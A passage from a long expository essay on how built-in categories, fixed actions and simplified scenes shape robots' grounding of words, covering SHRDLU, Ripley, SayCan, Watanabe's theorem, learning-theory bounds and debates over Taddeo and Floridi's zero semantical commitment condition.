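| object words | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| all words | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The first and last systems have almost equal overall averages (0.706 and 0.713), but their scores for some words differ greatly. The score for "blue" fell from 0.96 with preset categories to 0.56 without them, while "banana" rose from 0.25 to 0.64. With preset categories, the system could learn "blue" from the 3 colour features alone. Without them, it had to find the same information among 700 features unrelated to colour. Like the infant shape bias, the category "colour" directs the learner to particular features.

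Pillai and colleagues tested each classifier on three or four positive images and four to six negative ones. A classifier that accepted every image would score between 0.50 and 0.67, so the 0.61 for raw features is not by itself evidence of learning, and neither is the 0.56 for "blue". Their method's advantage over the system with preset categories also depends on the length of the compressed list. They chose 50 numbers after trying several lengths, and the average dropped to 0.66 with 12 numbers and 0.63 with 100, both below the score of the preset-category system. On the 300 household objects, their method scored 0.46, compared with 0.39 for features from a large pretrained network.

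Both systems still rely on decisions made beforehand. Richards and colleagues took their features from a network designed to sort objects into classes, with one output for each of the 51 classes in their collection. The system therefore had to learn a word like "ceramic" from scores for things like mugs and bowls. Features from an earlier layer of the network did about equally well (0.684), so this closed list seems to have done little harm. But every test object belonged to one of the 51 classes, so the experiment could not show how well the features would work for an unfamiliar kind of object.

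The images also showed one object each, already cut out of its surroundings. A robot in a kitchen has to find the objects first, and a list of known classes can interfere with that too. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) is about systems designed to find both known and unknown objects. These systems learn what counts as an object mainly from the known classes, so they often miss objects that look very different from those classes, and a robot can't ask about an object it has missed or decline to name it.

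Finally, the words came from people who described photographs. They could say that a mug was white or ceramic, but not that it was hot or heavier than it looked. The systems had no preset list of words, but they could learn words only for what these people could see and thought worth mentioning.

### What a closed list does for control

A closed list lets designers check everything a robot could take a command to mean. The tabletop robot has 72 full commands, so a team could try each one in an afternoon and delete any it disliked. In the study by Richards and colleagues, workers used 1,965 different words. If each word had a classifier, there would be about 1.9 million two-word descriptions, too many for anyone to try.

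This helps with control, but it covers only the robot's interpretations, not the objects it might apply them to. If the robot drops the teal mug in place of a wooden block, its log will show a blue cylinder and a completed command, as it would after a successful test. The robot has mistaken an unforeseen object for a familiar one, and nobody reading the list of 72 commands would have reason to suspect the error.

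Designers can keep the list and let the robot refuse, which adds only one outcome to test. How often it should refuse depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that dropping the wrong object is 20 times as bad as refusing a request. If the robot is right with probability p, acting has an expected loss of 20(1 − p) and refusing has a loss of 1, so it should act only when p is above 95%. The models that Miller and colleagues tested had to discard about nine in ten of their correct answers to meet even the looser standard of being right 95% of the time on average.

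That test was harsh, because it included as many unknown images as known ones. At the threshold that kept 95% of correct answers, CLIP, one of the six models, gave about 29,000 correct answers and wrongly named about 34,000 things that weren't on the list. If unknown objects had been a tenth as common, it would have wrongly named about 3,400. So a robot that too rarely declines to name things in a cluttered kitchen may make far fewer such errors on a table its designers have cleared. It could still confuse familiar things with one another, as CLIP did in 38% of the photographs whose correct name was on the list.

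## Fixed actions and simplified scenes: what the robot can do

A robot that interprets a command correctly still needs a movement that carries it out. In the systems described here, designers wrote or trained these in advance and tested them in scenes simple enough for the movements to work.

### Verbs as programs

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Users typed English sentences to direct a simulated arm that moved blocks and pyramids on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes how the program could carry out commands, answer questions and accept new information, using the conversation so far and its knowledge of the world to interpret each sentence. This knowledge could be extensive because the simulated world was tiny. A database held facts such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2".

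Each verb was a procedure that called other procedures. To grasp a block, the program first checked that the arm could move such an object and was not already holding it. If the arm held something else, a second procedure found somewhere to put that object down. The hand then moved to the top centre of the block. When a user typed "pick up a big red block", the arm first moved a green block, which the user had not mentioned, off the red one.

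Users could also teach SHRDLU new nouns. "Steeple" was not in its vocabulary, but once a user had defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one. As in Harnad's "zebra" example, the new word was defined by combining existing symbols. This worked because the program already had symbols for the parts and a procedure for stacking them. SHRDLU never had to find a block in a camera image or hold a slippery one. Winograd said in 1991 that he had worked through the demonstration dialogue line by line and had never tried to make a program that other people could sit down and use.

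Ripley, Deb Roy's robot arm, handled objects on a real table, so its hand-written verbs included sensor checks. In *Ripley, Hand Me the Cup!*, Roy, Hsiao and colleagues define "pick up" as a sequence of tests and movements. The robot checks that the object is in view and extends its head, which carries the cameras and gripper, until the object appears large in the image. It closes the gripper until the touch sensors register contact, and then pulls back. If a test fails, the robot retries the last movement once before giving up.

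Some of Ripley's adjectives also depended on movements. "Heavy" stood for a range of forces that the joints registered during lifting. If a user asked for "the heavy one" and Ripley had not yet lifted the objects, it lifted them to find out which was heavy. So a request for one object could make the robot pick up others. This was harmless with beanbags, but it might spill full glasses.

### Searching a declared space of symbols

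Grounding graphs, a method that Stefanie Tellex and others introduced in 2011, use probabilities to connect each phrase of a sentence to symbols that the designers have declared. Paul, Barbu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Grounding Graphs for Language Understanding with Accrued Visual-Linguistic Context*, define the space of possible symbols roughly as follows:

Γ = { γ(σ, R) : σ ∈ Ω, R ⊆ Υ }

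Here Ω is the set of relations, Υ is the set of things in the workspace (including the robot and the user), and R is any selection of those things. Each predicate γ(σ, R), such as PickUp(person, box), means that relation σ holds for the things in R.

The robot splits a sentence into phrases. For each phrase i and each candidate symbol j, it estimates the probability that a true/false variable φᵢⱼ is true, meaning that the phrase refers to that symbol. For "Pick up the block on the table", the best set of symbols is:

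Block(o₁) ∧ EndEffector(o₂) ∧ Table(o₃) ∧ On(o₁, o₃) ∧ Contact(o₂, o₁)

A motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm, then searches for a movement that brings the end effector (the gripper) into contact with the block.

Users can extend part of this space by telling the robot facts. If a user says "the fruit and the box on the table are my snack", the robot can use this fact to interpret a later command to "pack up my snack". Such facts mainly help it work out which objects a command refers to. One example fact is that an object is "forbidden", but this would keep the gripper away from the object only if designers also connected the fact to the motion planner. The planner has its own list of motion types, such as picking, placing and pointing.

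The search is also easier when there are few objects. Ten objects allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, and twenty allow more than a million. Paul and colleagues therefore have the robot work out only the relations relevant to a command. They also tell it where each object starts and give it a detector for a known set of object classes.

### SayCan: a language model chooses from a list

A large language model can suggest how to deal with a spilled drink, but its suggestion may require a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this problem with SayCan, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of skills. Each skill π has a short description ℓ, such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives it this score:

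score(π) = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

The first term is the probability that the language model assigns to the description as the next step for instruction i. The second is the probability that the robot would complete the skill (c) from its current state s. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the language model's input, and scores the whole list again. It stops when "done" has the highest score.

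Ahn and colleagues estimated the chance of success differently for each type of skill. For picking things up, they trained a neural network to estimate it from the camera image, then rescaled the output so that values of 0.2 or less became 0 and values of 0.5 or more became 1. For moving around, they used the distance to a known location. For putting things down, they fixed the value at 1. For "done", they fixed it at 0.1 so that the robot would stop if no skill was feasible.

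Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" when no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot followed the language model alone, it would try to pick up a sponge it can't see. Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success makes it look for a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the network's output for picking it up might rise from 0.23 to 0.44, which raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.80. If the usefulness is now 0.60, the score is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the robot picks up the sponge.

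Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in the real office kitchen that the mock one was modelled on. Three people judged each plan and each performance, which counted as a success if at least two of them said it was.

| System | Valid plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
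| Language model's score alone | 67% | not reported |
| Instruction replaced by the most similar known command | not applicable | 9% |
| Instruction sent directly to the network that moves the robot | not applicable | 0% |

Estimating the chance of success helped most with 11 instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was holding, raising the share of valid plans from 18% to 64%. The language model caused about two-thirds of the planning errors, often by stopping after one of two errands. It also handled "not" poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple.

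The 84% measures how well SayCan matched wording to skills it mostly had, not how much of what people want done in a kitchen it could plan. This is because some of the instructions came from people who knew what the robot could do. Others came from crowd workers who had read a description of an event, such as an apple being moved in front of them, and wrote what they would have asked for. Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills the system's main bottleneck.

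### What a list of permitted actions guarantees

SayCan's list does guarantee that the robot can only perform a sequence of listed skills, whatever the language model can generate about vacuum cleaners or hiring a cleaner. People can also read the plan and see how the alternatives scored.

But for a learned skill, the list fixes only the name, not the movement. SayCan's network for picking things up learned from 68,000 demonstrations, which people gave by steering ten robots over 11 months, and from 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves. Ahn and colleagues left out episodes in which a robot had hit its surroundings. This makes collisions less likely, but the list doesn't prevent the network from knocking over a glass on the way to the sponge.

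The robot puts things down with a scripted movement. The arm descends until it meets a supporting surface, and then the gripper opens. The chance of success is always 1, so the score is the same whether the surface is a counter or a hot stove.

The score has no term for harm. One test instruction was to throw away all the items on the table. If one of them is a bottle of water that somebody still wants, throwing it away scores about the same as throwing away an empty can, because the two actions are equally useful and feasible.

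Permitted actions that are harmless individually can do harm in combination. Suppose the tabletop robot puts the blue cylinder on the mat, near the edge of the table, and then pushes the red cube to the mat. The cube may knock the cylinder to the floor. A wooden cylinder would survive the fall, but the teal mug, which the robot also classifies as a cylinder, would break.

Such combinations take much longer to test than the 72 single commands. At two minutes each, the 5,184 ordered pairs would take about 173 hours, and the 373,248 sequences of three would take about six years of full-time work. These totals are for only one starting arrangement of the objects.

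Formal logic can replace some of this testing, but only for conditions that somebody has written down. Tellex and colleagues give the example of "Grab an apple", which temporal logic expresses as a requirement that the robot eventually grabs one. An algorithm may guarantee this, but the robot meets the requirement even if its arm knocks a mug off the table on the way.

### The cleared table as a prior

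The scene also limits what can go wrong, although it isn't in any list of categories or actions. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) described Ripley's world as a small tabletop covered with a white cloth, and attributed the robot's small vocabulary to those surroundings. Without the cloth and table, the software would have had to do more. The imaginary tabletop robot relies on similar assumptions, and each can fail if someone moves the robot to a kitchen.

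Ripley's software found objects by their difference in colour from a known background, as Roy, Hsiao and Mavridis explain in *Mental Imagery for a Conversational Robot*. If the tabletop robot does the same on a worktop with blue tiles, it may mistake a tile for a blue cube and try to push it to the tray. On a white cloth, it may not detect a white mug at all. If so, it can't move the mug on request or plan a path around it.

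The robot also assumes that everything stands on the table. Ripley used one camera and had no measurement of depth, so it worked out each object's position by assuming that the object touched the tabletop. Suppose the tabletop robot's camera hangs at height H, and a mug stands on a shelf at height h, a horizontal distance d from the point below the camera. The line of sight through the base of the mug meets the table too far out, and the error is

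error = d × h / (H − h)

With the camera 100 cm above the table, the shelf at 20 cm and the mug 40 cm to the side, the error is 10 cm, which is enough for the gripper to miss the mug. The mug also covers about 56% more of the image than it would on the table, because it is closer to the camera. A robot that tells shapes apart by area, as Hristov's did, might give the same mug a different name on the shelf.

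Spacing objects apart keeps their patches of colour from merging, and it also leaves room for the robot's movements. A gripper needs space for a finger on each side of an object, and a mug wedged between plates in a sink doesn't leave any. A push needs a clear path, so a glass behind a cube is a problem when the robot pushes the cube. In either case, the robot could break something even if it identified every object correctly.

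Finally, these robots often assume that nobody else moves anything. Ripley did not update its three-dimensional model of the scene while moving, which made tracking simpler and the model more accurate. But if someone in a kitchen picks up a mug while the robot is reaching for it, a robot relying on its earlier model would reach for where the mug used to be, and the person's hand might still be there. Paul and colleagues criticise many earlier language systems for assuming that the world is static and that perception is entirely reliable. Their own robot keeps its past observations and can refer back to them.

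SayCan worked without a white cloth, but Ahn and colleagues still told it where objects were and limited its tests to 15 objects and five locations. They gave it 15 instructions that spelled out each step, such as "pick up the apple and bring it to me", in a mock kitchen and in a real one with the same objects. In both kitchens, 93% of its plans were valid, but the robot carried out 13 of the 15 instructions in the mock kitchen and only 7 in the real one. The sample is small, but since the plans were equally good, the difference probably comes from how well the learned movements worked in the new surroundings.

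The scene also affects how much a robot's safety record proves. SayCan's objects were mostly drinks and packets of snacks, along with an apple and a sponge. If such a robot causes no injuries, the reason may be its list of skills or the absence of knives and boiling water. Alberts's claim about control is therefore harder to test, because the robots with the most built-in categories and actions usually also worked in the safest scenes.

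### Why the robot cannot learn "wipe"

A robot can learn a word from examples only if the examples can change something in the robot. Ripley learned "red" by adjusting the range of colours that the word covered. But Roy's group had written the whole chain of tests and movements for "pick up", and training did not change it. Even a thousand examples of "wipe" would therefore not have given Ripley a wiping movement, although the group planned to develop ways of learning such chains.

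Grounding graphs leave a similar gap. Paul and colleagues include sliding among the events their robot can recognise when a person does it, but not among their examples of what the robot can do itself. The closest it could get to wiping might be the condition Contact(cloth, table), which its planner could satisfy by laying the cloth on the table and stopping.

Wiping also needs parameters, the values that change from one performance to the next. Each of Ripley's verbs took one parameter, the object to act on, though Roy and colleagues were working on verbs that could also take a tool and a manner of acting. "Wipe the table with the cloth" needs a surface, a tool, an area to cover and a pressure. "Wipe gently" and "scrub" differ mainly in pressure, so a robot with no setting for pressure cannot represent the difference.

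Even a robot that makes the right movement by chance needs a test of success to learn from it. Ahn and colleagues had people watch videos of SayCan's robot practising its skills, and counted an attempt as a success if two out of three viewers agreed that it had succeeded. The tabletop robot's features may not register a puddle of clear water, and if they don't, no test based on them can show whether the robot has wiped the table.

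SayCan's language model can explain what "wipe" means and how to do it, but the robot has no wiping action. When a user mentioned a spill, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and stopped. To add wiping, designers would have to provide a movement, a description of it and a way to estimate its chance of success, and preferably an example for the language model.

Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, but adding the words to its list was easy compared with making the movements reliable. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only 33% of them, mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer far enough or close it completely. The estimate of success could not reflect this risk, because it counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer.

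Fixed movements are still on sale. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes an online store run by the robot maker Unitree, where owners can download a skill with one tap. Every skill replays a recorded motion, and none can adjust the robot's grip to avoid bruising a piece of fruit.

Designers can instead provide smaller actions and let a language model combine them. Jena and colleagues describe systems in which the model writes a short program using a fixed library of commands for perception and movement. (Some newer robots also write and keep skills of their own.) If the library includes a command that moves the hand to any position, a program could repeat it to move a cloth back and forth, a wiping movement that no designer had written. The robot would still need a way to control pressure and to recognise a clean table.

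Smaller actions also make the robot harder to check. If the hand can move to any of 4,000 points above the table, there are about 10¹⁸ paths of five steps. Some of these paths wipe the table, but others sweep the mug off it. Designers can't test them all in advance, so they would need a safety filter or some other way to check each movement just before the robot makes it.

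## Whether a learner could start with no priors

Several results in philosophy, logic and learning theory show that a robot cannot learn from examples without some preferences to start with. Designers therefore cannot remove every prior, even though each one described so far stopped a robot from learning something. These results don't show that anyone has to write a list of categories.

### Quine's rabbit

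In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "animal", "white" or "dinner". More examples would eliminate some of these. If the speaker also says "gavagai" when a brown rabbit appears, the word probably doesn't mean "white". Other meanings would fit any number of examples. Quine suggested "undetached rabbit parts", because pointing at a rabbit always means pointing at those too.

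Undetached parts hardly matter for grounding in the weak sense. A robot that fetches a toy rabbit also fetches all its attached parts, so the speaker gets the right thing whether the robot has learned that "rabbit" means the whole toy or its undetached parts. Robots have more trouble with meanings that fit every example so far but differ on the next one. After five blue cups, "cup" could mean "cup", "blue", "cup or kettle" or "cup until Friday and spoon afterwards". Further examples rule out some of these meanings, but infinitely many always remain. The robot has to favour some of them over the rest to predict whether the word applies to the next object.

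### Watanabe's theorem

The robot needs a preference among predicates before it can apply "cup" to whatever most resembles the cups it has seen. A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 implies that, without such a preference, every object resembles every other to the same degree.

The imaginary tabletop robot distinguishes 12 kinds of object, such as the red cube and the blue cylinder. Suppose it has a separate predicate for every possible set of these kinds, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 predicates. One is "blue", which is true of three kinds. Another is true of only the blue cube and the red ball.

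A predicate that the blue cube and the blue ball share has the answer yes for both. Its answers for the other ten kinds can be anything, so the two objects share 2¹⁰ = 1,024 predicates. The blue cube and the red ball also share 1,024, as does any other pair. For each pair, another 1,024 predicates are true of only the first object and 1,024 of only the second, so the pair shares one-third of the predicates that are true of at least one of them. Watanabe named this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

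Which predicates look contrived depends on the vocabulary. To an English speaker, "blue" seems to name a real property, while "blue cube or red ball" seems contrived. Take just four objects: a blue cube, a blue ball, a red cube and a red ball. Let "matched" apply to the blue cube and the red ball. For someone who grew up with the words "blue" and "matched", "cube" is the contrived predicate, since it means "blue and matched, or red and not matched". There is no purely logical reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other.

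Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, had made a similar point with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and found to be green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions for the first emerald examined afterwards. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

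Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines several ways to avoid the conclusion that all things are equally similar. One is to drop all predicates that nothing satisfies, but this changes nothing, because no two objects shared those predicates anyway. Another is to keep only the most specific predicates, such as "blue cube". Things of different kinds then share no predicates, so they all resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson concludes that properties have to count differently towards resemblance, according to how natural or important they are.

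How much two objects resemble each other depends on the weights given to their features. Suppose only the robot's four colours and three shapes count, and colour counts three times as much as shape. The blue cube and the blue ball share a weight of 3 out of a total of 5 (3 for blue, 1 for cube and 1 for ball), so their resemblance is 0.6. The blue cube and the red cube share 1 out of 7, or about 0.14. If shape counts three times as much as colour, the two results are swapped.

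A robot can have these weights without anyone listing them. If it compares raw colour values from its camera, it will measure teal as closer to blue than to red, because of how the camera encodes colour and which formula the robot uses for distance. But somebody chose the camera and the formula, and both are priors.

### Bias and the no-free-lunch result

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the corresponding argument about learning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used "bias" for anything other than agreement with the training examples that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. A learner without bias can't go beyond its examples. Suppose someone tells the tabletop robot, for each of 11 of its 12 kinds of object, whether a new word applies. Of the 4,096 possible categories, two still fit, one that includes the twelfth kind and one that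 doesn't, and the examples give no reason to choose either.

Mitchell suggested useful biases, including knowledge of the subject, the purpose of the learning and a preference for simple generalisations. His argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not which one it needs.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which extend this argument to the average performance of any learning method. Suppose the robot has heard whether the word applies to 8 of the 12 kinds. Sixteen categories still fit, and eight of them include any given one of the four remaining kinds. If all categories are equally likely, the robot will be right about the remaining kinds half the time on average, whatever method it uses, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the examples suggest.

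This version of the result assumes that every category is equally likely and that only unseen objects count towards the score. The second assumption is reasonable for testing generalisation, but the first is unrealistic for words. If people picked the meanings of words at random from the 4,096 categories, few words would have meanings as simple as "blue" or "cube", and children could learn words only by memorising every case. The words people use have survived because earlier generations could learn them. A robot whose biases suit such words can score well above half on them, and it scores below half only on words that nobody uses.

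A robot might acquire its biases from experience, as children seem to acquire the shape bias. But it then relies on another assumption, that new words will resemble the words it has already learned. Learning can replace many priors, but the robot has to start with at least one.

### How many examples a bias saves

A standard bound from learning theory roughly measures how much a bias helps a learner. Suppose a robot describes objects by ten yes/no features, such as "red" or "has a handle", so it can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of object. It considers a set H of possible categories, one of which is the correct meaning of a new word. It sees m randomly chosen objects, hears whether the word applies to each, and picks any category in H that matches all m answers.

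Let ε be the share of errors the designers will tolerate. A category that is wrong more often than this fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). Since H contains |H| categories, the chance that at least one bad category fits every example is at most |H| exp(−εm). To keep this below δ, the chance of failure that the designers will accept, it is enough that

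m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose the designers tolerate errors on 10% of objects (ε = 0.1) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05). If the robot considers only conjunctions, such as "red and has a handle", it can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 categories, plus one that applies to nothing. The formula gives 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples.

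If the robot considers every possible category, H has 2¹⁰²⁴ members, a number with 309 digits. The formula now gives about 7,128 examples, although only 1,024 distinct objects exist.

Both figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and the robot may need far fewer. For conjunctions, it can start with the first object to which the word applies, require all ten of that object's features, and drop each requirement that a later positive example doesn't meet. Suppose the word depends on two features, and all ten vary independently and are each present half the time. There is then a 97% chance that nine positive examples will remove all eight irrelevant requirements. About one object in four is positive, so the robot would typically need around 36 random examples, compared with the 140 given by the formula.

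The figure for all categories is also too high. If the 1,024 objects are equally common, about 2,360 random examples will on average include 90% of them, and the robot can remember the answers for those. But it can't generalise to the rest. For each object it hasn't seen, half of the categories that still fit the examples include the object and half exclude it, so somebody has to tell the robot whether the word applies.

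A robot limited to conjunctions needs fewer examples because almost every other category is excluded. One of the excluded categories is "red or round", so the robot can never learn a word with that meaning. Designers can avoid this by making the bias a preference. They give each category a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and replace ln |H| in the formula with ln(1/w). If the conjunctions share half of the total weight equally and all the other categories share the other half, a conjunction needs only about 147 examples instead of 140. The robot can then also learn "red or round", though it needs about 7,135 examples.

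So with seven extra examples, the robot no longer has to exclude anything its features can express. Children's shape bias has this same advantage over CELL's restriction to outlines. The calculation ignores the possibly enormous computing time needed to search the larger set. It also assumes the robot already has the ten features.

### The demand that no meaning be built in

Some philosophers want a robot to start with less built in than these results seem to allow. Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* that a solution must explain how an artificial agent could develop meanings for its symbols from scratch. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", the agent cannot have innate meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols can supply meanings from outside. The agent can have its own computational, perceptual and other abilities, as long as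 these do not already involve meaning.

They applied this condition to eight proposals from 1990 to 2003 and found that none met it.

| How symbols were to get their meaning | What Taddeo and Floridi object to |
|---|---|
| Neural networks find the features that members of a category share (Harnad's proposal) | Human labels, or built-in biases and feature detectors |
| The agent groups things by their use in a task | The standards of usefulness |
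| The agent learns by trial and error which actions achieve its goals | The goals, rewards and punishments |
| A learning program builds descriptions of categories | The selected descriptions or sorted examples it starts from |
| Two robots agree on names in a guessing game | The assumption that the robots can already interpret symbols |
| A robot groups its actions by how its distance from objects changes over time | The coordinate system in which it plots distance against time |
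| Simulated robots imitate a teacher | The teacher's complete vocabulary |
| A robot head called Kismet learns to ask for things by name | The trainer's pairing of words with things, and Kismet's built-in precursors of language |

Kismet also illustrates Quine's problem. Its trainer held up a green object and said "green", then hid the object until Kismet asked for it by making a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi argue that Kismet would learn the word only as a name for that one object, much as "Blackie" might be the name of a black dog, and would not apply it to other green things. They attribute this to Kismet's lack of internal representations of categories.

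Taddeo and Floridi claim only that the eight systems leave the philosophical problem unsolved, not that they fail to work. Even so, some of the verdicts are hard to reconcile with the third part of the condition. A robot that plots distance against time is processing sensor readings, which seems to be one of the computational abilities the condition allows. The objection to Harnad is similar. Taddeo and Floridi argue that even networks that learn without labels need "built-in biases and feature-detectors", which they count as meaning supplied by a human.

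If every bias counts as meaning, Mitchell's argument implies that no agent can both meet the condition and generalise from examples. If some biases count only as abilities, an agent might be able to meet the condition, but then a better argument is needed for the objections to Harnad's networks and to the robot that plots distances.

### An attempt to meet the condition

Two years later, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi proposed an agent that they believe meets the condition. They describe its design but report no experiment with it. Their example is FOTOC, an imaginary robot that moves around a laboratory and senses light and dark.

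FOTOC consists of two machines. The first deals with the surroundings, and each action or perception puts it into an internal state. It can't register small differences, so turning left by 15° and by 30° may produce the same state. The second machine reads this state even more coarsely, picks an arbitrary symbol and stores the two together. If it later receives a state that it can't distinguish from the stored one, it uses the same symbol again. If e is the robot's interaction with its surroundings, f turns the interaction into a state and g turns the state into a symbol, then

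symbol = g(f(e))

If the second machine cannot tell left turns from right turns, the symbol comes to stand for turning in general. FOTOC has grouped its movements without anyone giving it a category called "turning". Taddeo and Floridi stress that the symbol gets its meaning from the action, not from any goal behind it. They compare the process to a sunflower following the sun, which requires no understanding.

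The robot still has to learn to use its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suggest it could do this through Hebb's rule, by which connections grow stronger the more often they are used, and simulated evolution. Agents compete locally for energy, and those that form stable links between states and symbols get more of it from their surroundings. These agents survive, and their descendants can later share symbols, for example to warn each other of predators.

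But in such a simulation, somebody would have to decide how much energy each kind of behaviour earns. In their earlier review, Taddeo and Floridi rejected another researcher's appeal to artificial evolution because the programmer chooses the environment and the fitness formula. With local competition, no single formula applies to the whole population, but the programmer still chooses what to reward. FOTOC's coarse sensing is also a bias in Mitchell's sense, because it makes some movements count as the same before the robot has learned anything.

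The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka also argues that the proposal fails to meet its own condition. She finds its notion of action defective and the link between symbols and internal states too loose. Her most important objection is that FOTOC's symbols can't misrepresent anything. Suppose a faulty sensor puts FOTOC into its "dark" state in a bright room. If the symbol stands for that state, FOTOC has still used it correctly, whereas a robot that applies the word "cup" to a kettle has made a mistake. Bielecka adds that FOTOC itself has no use for the symbols, so it is unclear why it should have them. Ziemke had made the same complaint about Regier's program.

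Using a symbol correctly or incorrectly requires a standard of success, and Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that an agent has such a standard only if it has goals. But Taddeo and Floridi's condition rules out both built-in and externally supplied standards of success. So if FOTOC has goals, it breaks the condition, and if it has none, it is like the sunflower and its symbols mean nothing. Müller concludes that nothing can meet the condition. He adds that it seems to exclude even the evolution of meaning in animals, since a species passes on innate abilities.

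### Steels's claim that the problem is solved

Luc Steels, who studies how robots can develop languages, set a less strict standard in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He points out that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could already follow commands such as going to the next room and approaching a big pyramid. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and written it into the software. Later robots learned such meanings from examples. Steels thinks this is not enough, because people choose the examples and supply the words, so "the semantics are still coming from us humans".

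Steels requires robots to create their own categories, connect them to what they sense and agree on words for them. He considers the symbol grounding problem solved because his robots did this with colours in guessing games. Nobody gave the robots a list of colours or words, but they started with a script for the game and a shared goal. When another researcher asked what was innate, Steels named the basic machinery, such as a memory that links two things in both directions and the ability to handle sequences.

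Müller objects that people defined success in the game, so it is unclear for whom the robots succeed. He compares the robots to a model of lactation, which produces no milk. But he also thinks the problem most worth solving is how to explain and reproduce the role of meaning in behaviour, leaving aside whether a machine experiences understanding. By that standard, Steels's robots partly solve the problem, and where their goal came from matters much less.

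Even then, naming colours is a small part of language. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thinks research is most needed on the step from symbols that point to things to symbols that relate to other symbols. A robot that can name horses and stripes still has to learn how words combine before it can understand a definition of "zebra".

### Biases in learning and built-in meanings

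Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of prior as one. A learning bias makes a robot favour some generalisations over others, while a built-in meaning links a particular symbol to particular things before the robot has learned anything.

Designers could give the tabletop robot a rule to prefer categories whose members have similar colour values. This bias would help the robot learn "teal" as well as "blue", or the colour words of a language that divides the spectrum differently. If they instead give it the words "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue" with a range of colour values for each, they have built in four meanings. Watanabe's theorem and Mitchell's argument show that the robot needs something like the rule, but they give no reason to think it needs the four built-in meanings.

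This distinction also applies to goals. A robot rewarded for bringing the object a person asked for will favour categories that help it do so, but the reward does not specify what "cup" means. Taddeo and Floridi would still object to the reward. There is little reason to share their objection if the aim is grounding in the weak sense, since the designers want the robot to fetch the right cup.

Removing built-in meanings does not necessarily let a robot learn more. CELL started without a list of words, but it still couldn't learn "red". A robot's ability to learn an unforeseen word depends more on whether examples can override its priors than on whether those priors contain meanings. For example, a robot that starts with four colour words can learn "teal" if it can redraw their boundaries and add a fifth.

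The difference also matters for control, because designers can read a list of four colours and know what the robot will take each word to mean. If the robot instead has a preference for similar colour values, its categories depend on the examples it later receives, so designers cannot know them in advance. They would have to test what each word means after the robot learns it, and again whenever further examples change the meaning.

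## Robots and agents that learn with little built in

Every learner needs some bias, but researchers have built systems that start without built-in meanings. These systems form categories from rewards, games with other robots, handling objects or recordings of a child's life. Each learned something nobody had specified. Their designers still decided a great deal, and often only the simulator or the reward limited what the learner did.

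### An agent that learns words from rewards

One of Alberts's examples of a bootstrapped learner is the agent in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), by Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The agent moves around virtual rooms, seeing them from its own position, and receives a written instruction. In the basic task, a room holds two objects and the instruction is a single word, such as "pencil", that fits only one of them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for walking to the right object and selecting it, and −1 for selecting the wrong one. A new episode with other objects begins after the agent makes a choice, or after 300 steps without one.

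The agent is one neural network with four modules. The vision module turns each image of 84 × 84 pixels into a grid of numbers, and the language module turns the instruction into a list of 128 numbers. A mixing module joins the two. An action module, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, then produces a probability for each possible movement and an estimate of the reward still to come:

V(s) = E[ Σₖ λᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | sₜ = s ]

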